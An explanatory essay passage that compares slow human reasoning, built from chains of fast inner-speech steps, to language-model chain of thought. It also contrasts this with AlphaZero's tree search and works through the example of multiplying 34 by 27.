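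In Carruthers's version, a person mentally rehearses an action, such as saying a sentence. The rehearsal creates an image of the result, which for a sentence is inner speech. The fast processes that normally respond to the outside world also respond to this image, and may produce a new thought or another rehearsal. Frankish describes slow thinking as something a person does, much like talking to oneself, while the fast processes that make it possible happen inside the person.

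Multiplying 34 by 27 shows how this could work. Someone may think of splitting 27 into 20 and 7. Silently saying "34 times 20" brings 680 to mind, and "34 times 7" brings 238, perhaps after a few smaller steps. Hearing the two results together prompts the sum, 918. Each response is quick and fairly automatic, but the calculation is slow because it takes several of them in sequence.

A chain of thought follows a similar pattern. The same network produces every token, with no separate reasoning system, and each forward pass can use the output of earlier passes. This explains how DeepSeek could turn a text predictor into a reasoning model by rewarding useful sequences of outputs. It also helps explain the conflicting labels, since Kambhampati's description fits a single pass and Roitman's fits the whole sequence.

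The distinction between fast and slow thinking is useful even if everything is fast thinking in the end, because a sequence of fast steps can do things that a single step can't. Li and colleagues' small transformers had the same mechanism with and without writing, but repetition and a place to store results let them solve the shuffling problem, which shows that one mechanism can produce both kinds of performance.

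Carruthers's account of inner speech fits language models better than a division into neural and symbolic parts does, but not perfectly. He holds that inner speech works because the rest of the mind can respond to it. In a language model, some information passes from one cycle to the next without going through the text, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhymes did, so the chain of thought is an incomplete record.

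Tree search fits less well. AlphaZero also runs its network repeatedly, but a separate program uses a fixed formula to decide which position to examine next, instead of letting the network respond freely to its own earlier output. That program also keeps the records and chooses the final move. This arrangement is closer to the traditional picture of a slow process that directs a fast one.

The cyclical account also implies that slow thinking inherits the strengths and weaknesses of fast thinking. If someone multiplying 34 by 20 doesn't think of 680, or thinks of the wrong number, the next step won't help unless some later response exposes the mistake. A designer who accepts this account would train the fast responses that spot errors as carefully as those that produce the next step.
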